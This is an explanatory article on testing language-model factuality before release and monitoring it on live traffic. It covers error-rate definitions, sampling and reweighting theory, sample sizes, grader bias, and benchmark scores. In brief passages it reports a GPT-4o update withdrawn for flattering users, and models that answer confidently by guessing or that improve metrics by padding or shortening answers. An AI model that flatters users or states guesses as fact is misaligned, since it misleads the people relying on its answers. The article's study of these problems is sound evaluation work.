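# Testing language model factuality before release and monitoring it on live traffic

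## What factual reliability means and where it can be measured

A language model's factual reliability is the degree to which what it states as fact is true. Developers can measure it before release by asking the model a fixed set of questions and checking its answers, and after release by checking a sample of the answers that real users received. Both results depend on which questions were asked, what counted as a mistake and who did the checking.

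A factual error is a false claim stated as fact. It is usually called a hallucination, and OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the research paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Nothing in the form of these answers shows that they are wrong. They also disagree with one another, which a test that records only one answer per question would miss.

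### True of the world, or faithful to a document

Researchers also use "hallucination" for text that departs from a document the model is supposed to work from. This usage concerns faithfulness to the document, which differs from truth. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the regulator rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false. But if the article had the year wrong, a summary could repeat the error and still be faithful, whereas correcting the year without comment would make it unfaithful.

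Kalai and colleagues also mention a definition of hallucination as output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. By that definition, a correct guess at someone's birthday is still a hallucination.

The difference matters in practice because a grader, either a person or often another model, has to decide whether each answer is correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules a grader might follow when comparing an answer with a short reference answer. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date or a name is untrue. The rules give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail missing from the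 reference. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927", the answer fails under the faithfulness rule and passes under the factual-correctness rule.

The team then tried both rules on 900 answers that a human had labelled for factual correctness. The choice of rule sometimes made a large difference. The human had passed 147 answers from Mistral-7B, a small model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 144 of them when given instructions in the faithfulness style, and 40 when the instructions spelled out factual correctness, though it then also missed 17 real errors, up from none. On the same model's answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly failed 28 with the first instructions and 24 with the second, so a grader's strength alone does not determine which rule it applies.

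For a chatbot answering general questions with no document attached, truth is the standard that counts.

### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

A question with a single right answer allows three outcomes. The model gives the right answer, gives a wrong one, or abstains, meaning that it offers no specific answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of questions in the first group, the error rate is the share answered wrongly, and the three shares add up to 100%. OpenAI illustrates them with two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

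| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it nearly always guessed. OpenAI argues that most leaderboards rank by accuracy and so reward guessing. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while saying "I don't know" has none. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention zero, a penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

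The same table shows that gpt-5-thinking-mini was still often wrong when it did answer. It answered 48% of the questions and got a little more than half of those wrong (26 out of 48), compared with about three quarters for o4-mini. A low error rate alone also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that never answers has an error rate of zero. Comparing two models therefore requires at least two of the three numbers.

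### Wrong claims and faulty answers

Unlike a quiz answer, which contains one claim, a chatbot's advice on visiting Lisbon may contain a dozen, so errors can be counted by claim or by response. The claim-level error rate is the share of factual claims that are wrong. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim.

Suppose every claim has the same probability *e* of being wrong, and that errors strike independently of each other. One claim is right with probability 1 − *e*, and all *n* claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The response-level error rate is what remains:

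1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 2% and each answer has 8 claims, the response-level rate is 14.9%. If a new version cuts the claim-level rate by 23%, to 1.54%, but writes 10 claims per answer, the response-level rate is 14.4%. An answer would then contain a mistake almost as often as before, although it would also contain more information.

Something close to this happened in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a system card being the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model, covers conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Compared with GPT-5.4, the new model's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response. (The 2% and the 8 claims above are invented, and OpenAI's wording is slippery. A claim that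 is 23% more likely to be correct is not the same thing as 23% fewer errors: had GPT-5.4's claims been right more than about 81% of the time, the literal reading would put GPT-5.5 above 100%.)

The independence assumption is also questionable. If a model mistakes one person for another of the same name, most of the biography that follows will be wrong, so errors cluster in a few answers. At a claim-level error rate of 2% and 8 claims per answer, the response-level rate could be as low as 2%, if every faulty answer were entirely wrong, or as high as 16%, if no answer contained more than one error. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range. Converting one rate into the other reliably requires knowing how the errors cluster.

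Published figures are even harder to compare because the definitions change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses "hallucination rate" for several quantities. For gpt-5-thinking it is 40% on SimpleQA without web access, where it means the share of questions answered wrongly. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing on, a chart that OpenAI published with the card shows that 4.5% of the model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim. The independence formula, which would predict a response-level rate of about 29% for these answers of seven or eight claims each, does not apply because the claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate excludes them. By mid-2026 OpenAI had changed the definition again, and the response-level rate in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counts any error.

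A model can also lower either rate without becoming more reliable. It can lower its claim-level rate by padding answers with safe, obvious truths, and its response-level rate by saying less. In the same GPT-5 chart, the faster model gpt-5-main produced a major error in 11.6% of responses, against 20.6% for its predecessor GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8). Brevity probably explains part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because the claim-level rate also fell, from 12.9% to 9.6%.

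### Offline and online measurement

OpenAI defines two settings for measurement in the GPT-5 card's passage on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Offline evaluation tests the model on "a fixed, pre-defined set of messages that resemble production traffic" (real users' conversations with the released product) and that might draw out a bad response. Online measurement is "measurement against real traffic from early A/B tests", which give different versions to different groups of users.

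Both definitions are a little narrow for general use. SimpleQA is an offline test, but its questions hardly resemble what people type into ChatGPT, and online measurement can continue long after an A/B test ends. Offline and online measurement differ in whether a real user received the answer being evaluated.

Sycophancy fell both offline, where gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o, and online, where it dropped by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. For factual errors, the card reports only offline results, which is easy to miss because the chart discussed above is titled "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic". OpenAI took prompts representative of real conversations, had the models answer them, and graded the answers. An offline set like this, whose prompts come from real users, is a production-derived test set.

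Offline tests ask every version the same questions, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Their weakness is sampling bias, the error that arises when test prompts differ systematically from the prompts of interest. Often the difference is deliberate. Pre-release tests across the industry generally mix synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and real prompts that testers chose for their difficulty, according to OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on user-flagged conversations should run much higher than the true rates in production.

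Online measurement uses real users' questions, but these come without reference answers, and a user has already read an error by the time a grader finds it. The error rate can also change because of drift, which is unrelated to the model's training. Drift occurs when users start asking about other things, facts about the world change, or the company alters the surrounding system, such as the search tool.

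Deployment simulation falls between pre-release testing and live monitoring. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as a complement to the usual pre-release checks. The developer takes recent real conversations, has the unreleased model write the next answer, which no user sees, and uses the results to forecast how often the model will fail after release.

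### From candidate to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days because it flattered users. Although the fault was not factual, the case clearly shows the stages a new version goes through, and a version with too many factual errors would go through the same ones.

A candidate is a trained model that the developer is considering for release. OpenAI ran offline evaluations of its candidate on mathematics, coding and general chat, and had in-house experts talk to it at length. It also ran safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch. It then ran a small A/B test, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and decided by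 Sunday that it needed to act. That night, as a quick patch, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Between pre-release testing and full release, many companies use a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the new version first and the share grows as long as the measurements stay acceptable.

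At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block launches. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and other behavioural faults as possible reasons to block a launch.

Sources disagree about when deployment begins. OpenAI lists the small A/B test among its pre-deployment checks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation", which would include an A/B test. NIST's definition is more useful here because wrong answers reach people from that point on.

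Who can measure what also changes along the way:

| Stage | Measurements of factual error | Who can make them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Fixed question sets | The developer, and outsiders with early access |
| Candidate | Production-derived test sets, deployment simulation | Whoever holds the conversation records, usually the developer |
| A/B test or staged rollout | Graded samples of live answers from the old and new versions; user complaints | The company running the product |
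| Full release | The same live samples, repeated over time | The company running the product |
| Full release | Fixed question sets | Anyone with access to the model |
| After a rollback | Live samples, to see whether the old error rate has returned | The company running the product |

Many businesses build products on another company's model, and then neither company has complete information. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that developers may not know how people use their models unless those businesses collect that information and pass it on. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Even a developer with its own chatbot has incomplete data. For its simulation of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and it excluded conversations with images or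 other media.

The person deciding whether to release a candidate has offline scores and perhaps a forecast, but no live answers from the new version. A week later, whoever must decide whether to withdraw it has live answers, but most are ungraded, and users are already relying on them. What can these people learn from each measurement about the errors users will encounter, and how wrong can that measurement be?

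## What sampling theory says about a test set and a traffic sample

The error rate that users experience depends on what they ask and on how often the model gets each kind of question wrong. If everyday questions make up 70% of traffic, the model's error rate on them has a 70% weight in the overall rate. A test set's error rate is also a weighted average, but whoever compiled the test set chose the proportions.

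Suppose questions fall into types, numbered by *k*. Let *wₖ* be the share of traffic that belongs to type *k*, *vₖ* the type's share of the test set, and *eₖ* the model's response-level error rate on it. Then:

live error rate = Σ *wₖeₖ*

test error rate = Σ *vₖeₖ*

test error rate − live error rate = Σ (*vₖ* − *wₖ*) *eₖ*

The gap is zero if each question type has the same share in the test set as in traffic, or if the model errs equally often on every type. The gap is large when the test set is made up mostly of questions that users seldom ask and the model usually gets wrong, as many factuality tests are.

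### A test set can improve while users see more errors

Here is an example with three types and invented numbers:

| Question type | Share of traffic | Share of test set | Old version's error rate | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Specialist | 25% | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Obscure | 5% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| **Rate for users** | | | **5.4%** | **5.6%** |
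| **Rate on the test set** | | | **26.6%** | **20.7%** |

The old version's test result is almost five times the rate that users see, and obscure questions account for 24 of its 26.6 points. That does little harm as long as everyone knows the test is hard, but comparing versions on it is more dangerous. The new version looks much better on the test set yet is slightly worse for users, because it improved by ten points on questions they rarely ask and got one point worse on questions they ask all the time.

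For users, one extra percentage point of errors on everyday questions cancels a 14-point gain on obscure questions (0.70 ÷ 0.05). On the test set, it cancels a gain of only a sixth of a point (0.10 ÷ 0.60). A wide range of trades would therefore improve the test score while users see more errors, from just over a sixth of a point to just under 14 points gained on obscure questions for each point lost on everyday ones.

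Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a condition that rules out such a reversal. They place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculate how far, on average, the test questions would have to move along it to match the target mix. They multiply this distance by the steepest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along the scale. If the gap on the target mix exceeds the product, the test set must rank the models correctly. With the three types above at 0, 0.5 and 1, the distance is 0.575 and the steepest rate is 20 points per unit, so the product is 11.5 points. The gap for users is only 0.2 points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. But if an update changed every type's error rate by about the same amount, the product would be close to zero, and even a badly skewed test set would rank the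 versions correctly.

Sun and colleagues measured 25 popular benchmarks and found that 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. They use the even spread as a default when nothing is known about the target. A company with conversation records should instead measure how far a benchmark is from its own traffic.

A mismatch can also make a model look too good. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) represents a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line of possible questions, with errors growing in the gaps between them. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 units. The average gap is 5, but a question that falls at random on the line lands in a long gap 80% of the time, so the average gap a user encounters is 6.8. A benchmark that counted each gap once would therefore understate the errors users encounter. This conclusion assumes that users'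 questions are spread evenly along the line. Real users' questions concentrate on popular subjects, where models tend to know most, which counteracts this effect.

### When reweighting closes the gap

A developer who knows the traffic shares can correct the test result by calculating the error rate for each question type on the test set, then averaging those rates weighted by the shares. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. Each everyday question in the test set above then counts as seven questions (0.70 ÷ 0.10), and each obscure question counts as one-twelfth of a question. The reweighted error rates are 5.4% for the old version and 5.6% for the new one, so the reversal disappears. Estimating the shares takes fairly little work, because the developer can sort questions by type without knowing their answers.

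Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a reweighted score of this kind and state the two conditions it needs. Within each type, the model must err as often in deployment as on the benchmark. And every type that occurs in deployment must also occur in the benchmark. (Their experiments test their estimates of accuracy by type, so the support for the deployment score is purely mathematical.)

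*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) offers some practical evidence, though from programming rather than factual questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 40 tasks, giving each eligible project an equal chance of selection regardless of size. The average score across these samples was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of that bias and also made the scores less variable.

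The condition on error rates within a type is easy to break. Test questions are usually tidy and self-contained, whereas a user may type half a sentence that depends on something said five messages earlier. Let *tₖ* be the error rate on the test set's questions of type *k*, and *eₖ* the rate on users' questions of the same type. The gap then has two parts:

test error rate − live error rate = Σ (*vₖ* − *wₖ*) *tₖ* + Σ *wₖ* (*tₖ* − *eₖ*)

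Reweighting removes only the first sum. If the old version got 3% of users' everyday questions wrong but 2% of the everyday questions in the test set, the reweighted error rate would still be 5.4%, while users would see 6.1%. Dividing questions into finer types helps if it separates tidy questions from messy ones, but it leaves fewer test questions in each type.

Weighting can't make up for a type of question that the test set lacks. Suppose the test set had no obscure questions. Everyday and specialist questions contribute 3.4 points to the old version's live rate, and the missing 5% of traffic could add anything from 0 to 5 points, so the developer would know only that the live rate lies between 3.4% and 8.4%. Rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 100% gives a single figure of 3.6%, but assumes that the model handles obscure questions as well as the rest. Repeating the test doesn't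 fill the gap either. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, the improvement can go undetected however many times the developer runs the test.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) combines these cases in one decomposition. In its example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The paper splits such a drop into a part due to more of the hard but familiar cases, a part due to changed outcomes among similar people, and a part due to types of people who were rare or absent in the original data. Each part has a different remedy. For a test set, a changed mix calls for new weights, changed error rates call for freshly graded answers, and missing types call for new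 questions. Changed error rates can only be estimated for inputs that occur in both data sets.

### How many answers it takes

Even samples with exactly the right mix give slightly different results. The standard error measures this variation. For an error rate *p* estimated from *n* independent answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate will contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. With 1,000 randomly chosen live answers and a true rate of 5.4%, the standard error is 0.71 points, so a typical interval would run from about 4.0% to 6.8%.

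Applying the same formula to a test set requires an assumption about where its questions came from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, which evaluators often confuse. Uncertainty about the wider population is larger, and NIST's summary of the paper, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across that population.

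But that universe consists of questions like those in the benchmark, and users may ask different ones. Adding more questions reduces the standard error but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the live rate. With 10,000 questions, the test set above would give 26.6% with a standard error of less than half a point, and that estimate would still be 21.2 points away from the live rate.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a test set of 1,000 questions, only 100 are everyday questions, and those 100 have to represent 70% of traffic. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.06 points, the same as a random sample of about 450 live answers would give. A developer who plans to reweight from the start can reduce the standard error to 0.60 points, the lowest possible, by using roughly 51% everyday, 36% specialist and 13% obscure questions. So it is sensible to over-represent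 hard questions up to a point, as long as the developer reweights the results afterwards.

Comparing two versions takes far more data than measuring one. For two separate samples, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (the test's power).

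| Error rates to tell apart | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5.4% and 5.6%, live | about 204,000 |
| 5.4% and 6.4%, live | about 8,700 |
| 5.4% and 8.6%, live | about 1,000 |
| 26.6% and 20.7%, test set | about 800 |

A team that grades 1,000 live answers from each version can reliably detect a rise in the error rate only if it reaches about 8.6%. Detecting the actual rise of 0.2 points takes 204,000 graded answers per version, while about 800 test questions are enough to confirm the misleading improvement on the test set. Whether 0.2 points justifies that much grading depends on the product, but it means 2,000 more faulty answers in every million.

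Detecting the problem in advance takes fewer questions if the results are broken down by question type. About 3,800 everyday questions per version would be enough to detect the rise in error rate from 2% to 3%, and about 350 obscure ones per version would be enough to detect the fall from 40% to 30%. The results would show that the new version is better on obscure questions and worse on everyday ones, but not whether users are better off overall.

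### The same prompts for both versions

The calculation gets easier if both versions answer the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model, and when both versions face them, that difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. In symbols, the variance of the difference between scores *A* and *B* is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

where the covariance term measures how far the versions succeed and fail on the same prompts. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and so halves the number of prompts needed. (Miller's worked example says that it falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but Miller's own formula gives 1/12. The paper's estimate that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions inherits the slip, and should be about 727.)

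In practice, too, pairing roughly halves the number of prompts needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score alone. At that variance, telling 5.4% from 5.6% would take about 102,000 shared prompts instead of 204,000 separate ones per version.

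Two versions of one product might agree more often than Wang's pairs did, which would further reduce the number of prompts needed, but they must still disagree on at least 1.2% of prompts. Raising the error rate on everyday prompts from 2% to 3% changes the outcome on at least 0.7% of all prompts, and lowering the rate on obscure ones from 40% to 30% changes it on at least another 0.5%. Even with this minimum disagreement, the comparison needs about 23,500 prompts.

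Some of the remaining noise arises because the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but the reduction can't exceed two-thirds however many answers are averaged. Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging is well worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference falls from about 11 points with unpaired single answers to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

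Pairing is mostly an offline advantage, since in an ordinary A/B test nobody sees what the other version would have written.

Developers also often compare many candidates. If 20 of them are exactly as good as the current version, testing each at the 5% significance level will produce one false positive on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It can also calculate how many questions a comparison needs, allowing for questions that are hard for both models.

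### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas apply to independent answers. Test sets often contain several questions about the same passage or person, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping by passage made the standard error about three times as large (1.34 against 0.44), so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

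A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. Using mathematics problems generated from templates, Qiu found that the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. In the second case, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time instead of 95%. A sample with very few groups isn't enough to estimate how much groups differ, so Qiu suggests estimating that from earlier results. The approximation also assumes that the correlation is the same in every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's formula avoids this assumption by using the correlations in the data.

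Live traffic also has groups, since one person may ask ten questions about the same medicine. If each user in a sample contributed ten answers with a correlation of 0.05, the 204,000 answers needed per version would rise to about 296,000. Taking one answer per user avoids this problem but changes what the sample measures, because someone who asks one question a month then counts as much as someone who asks fifty a day. Errors also cluster within answers, so 8,000 claims from 1,000 answers provide less information than 8,000 independent claims would.

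### What the formulas take for granted

The theory assumes that the grader is always right. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of correct answers would add 0.9 points to the old version's live rate, more than four times the difference between the versions. Most of this would cancel in the comparison if the grader made the same mistakes on both versions, but it may well treat a longer or more confident style differently. Larger samples don't fix this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined evaluations in which a model does the grading. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. With more data, intervals that ignored those choices contained the true value less often, because they shrank around a biased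 result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that some corrections for grader error fail when the answers used to check the grader are a different mix from those it later grades.

The theory also assumes a stable population of questions, but *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) found that real prompts differ considerably between periods, groups of users and regions. Even a small shift would matter here. If about half a percent of traffic moved from everyday to obscure questions, the old version's live error rate would rise from 5.4% to 5.6% without any change to the model.

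## Fixed question sets: what they find and how they age

Most published factuality scores come from fixed question sets, or benchmarks. Their builders usually pick questions that current models get wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often users encounter errors. They are more useful for comparing models, provided that the answer key is right, the answers haven't leaked into training data and the facts haven't changed since the questions were written.

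### How the main sets are built

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 short questions with one answer each. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) presents SimpleQA as a harder successor to sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, on which models already scored too well for the results to distinguish them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both got fewer than half the SimpleQA questions right.

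The score usually reported is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. F1 gives some credit for abstaining, but it can hide a large difference in errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a repaired version of the set, where Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Claude attempted 36% of the questions and got 16% of the whole set wrong, while Gemini attempted 97% and got 69% of the whole set wrong.

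Haas and colleagues at Google began their repairs to SimpleQA by reducing repetition. The set contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all its questions ask for a date, so a model that is bad at dates loses more points than it should. The researchers kept one question per source document, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also dropped 809 questions, regardless of quality, because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use those pages. These cuts left 1,218 questions, and checks of the answer key and a final selection for difficulty reduced the set to 1,000.

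Short questions don't test most of what a chatbot writes. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a long answer into single claims and measures the share that a source supports. LongFact (Wei et al., 2024) applies the same approach to prompts that call for long answers. These tests come closer to measuring the claim-level error rate, but a true claim can count against the model if the source omits it. SimpleQA's paper leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

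Google's suite, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), averages four tests into one score. FACTS Parametric tests a model's memory with questions that many users have shown interest in and whose answers are supported by Wikipedia. FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness to a supplied document by asking for a long answer based on it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes the original version, which had 1,719 examples and a panel of three grading models from three companies, according to a review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Because the suite's overall average mixes truth with faithfulness, the separate scores are more useful to anyone interested in only one of them.

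*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a question set from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and revises or discards ambiguous ones. The team tries the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they are hard. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory and are told to answer only if they are confident.

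### What an 86% hallucination rate means

AA-Omniscience has four grades. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions. Then:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate has no correct answers in its denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The share of all questions answered wrongly is

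(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model failed to get right. GPT-5.5 failed to get 43% of the questions right, and 86% of 43% is 37%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page confirms this by giving the model a net score of 20, which is 57 minus 37.

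The same arithmetic works for later models:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |
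| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer question set) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 from the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns are calculations, as are the accuracies of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2, which follow from the published net scores. (Fable 5's row describes a blend of two models: Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Claude Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions.)

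GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7. When they gave a definite answer, GPT-5.5 was wrong 39% of the time and Opus 4.7 was wrong 30%. That difference is still real, and GPT-5.5 gave many more definite answers, but it is far smaller than the hallucination rates alone would suggest.

The hallucination rate can also rise without any new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 40%. If the next version correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one abstained on, and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 20 out of 30, or 67%. A milder version of this happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, when the hallucination rate rose by nine points but wrong answers as a share of all questions rose by less than two. The net score stayed level because accuracy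 rose too.

A model that knows very little can still have a very low hallucination rate if it declines most questions. Around September 2026, the lowest rate listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably declined almost everything. A model that always abstains gets a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have ranked fourth of 36 models when the test began. This matters much less now that the best model scores 67.

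The hallucination rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which is useful when a product can send unanswered questions to a search tool. On the current set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, at 4%, so each answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Neither is among the top three for net score, so their accuracy can't be much above two-thirds. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly but also makes more mistakes, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score treats that harm as equal to the benefit of a right answer.

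### What fixed sets do well

A grader with an answer key only has to compare two short pieces of text, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. Fixed sets also put no users at risk and allow paired comparisons. If the variance of a paired difference is about that of a single score, as Wang usually found, 3,000 shared questions are enough to detect a 2.2-point difference with 80% power between two versions that are right about 75% of the time. SimpleQA Verified is cleaner but has only 1,000 questions, so for models that are right about half the time, the difference has to be at least 4.4 points for the same power.

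Jackson and colleagues run each model once because scores vary little between runs. When they ran a sample of models ten times, the standard deviations were below 0.005. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale.

Repeating a test exactly requires the same grader and the same questions, but public leaderboards change both. AA-Omniscience first used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as its grader, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists GPT-5.6 Luna. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported that better grading had raised scores slightly. A developer who wants to compare a candidate with last year's model should therefore run last year's model again.

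### Questions chosen because models fail them

Selecting difficult questions can do fairly little harm to a comparison between models. In their last step, Haas and colleagues discarded 73 questions that all the leading models they tried had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, but each of those models lost the same number of correct answers, so their order by accuracy stayed the same.

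Choosing questions that particular models get wrong is riskier, because it handicaps those models and perhaps their close relatives. In several earlier steps, when the team had to pick one question from a group, it favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The handicap probably explains some but not all of these differences, since the later Gemini models' scores hardly changed.

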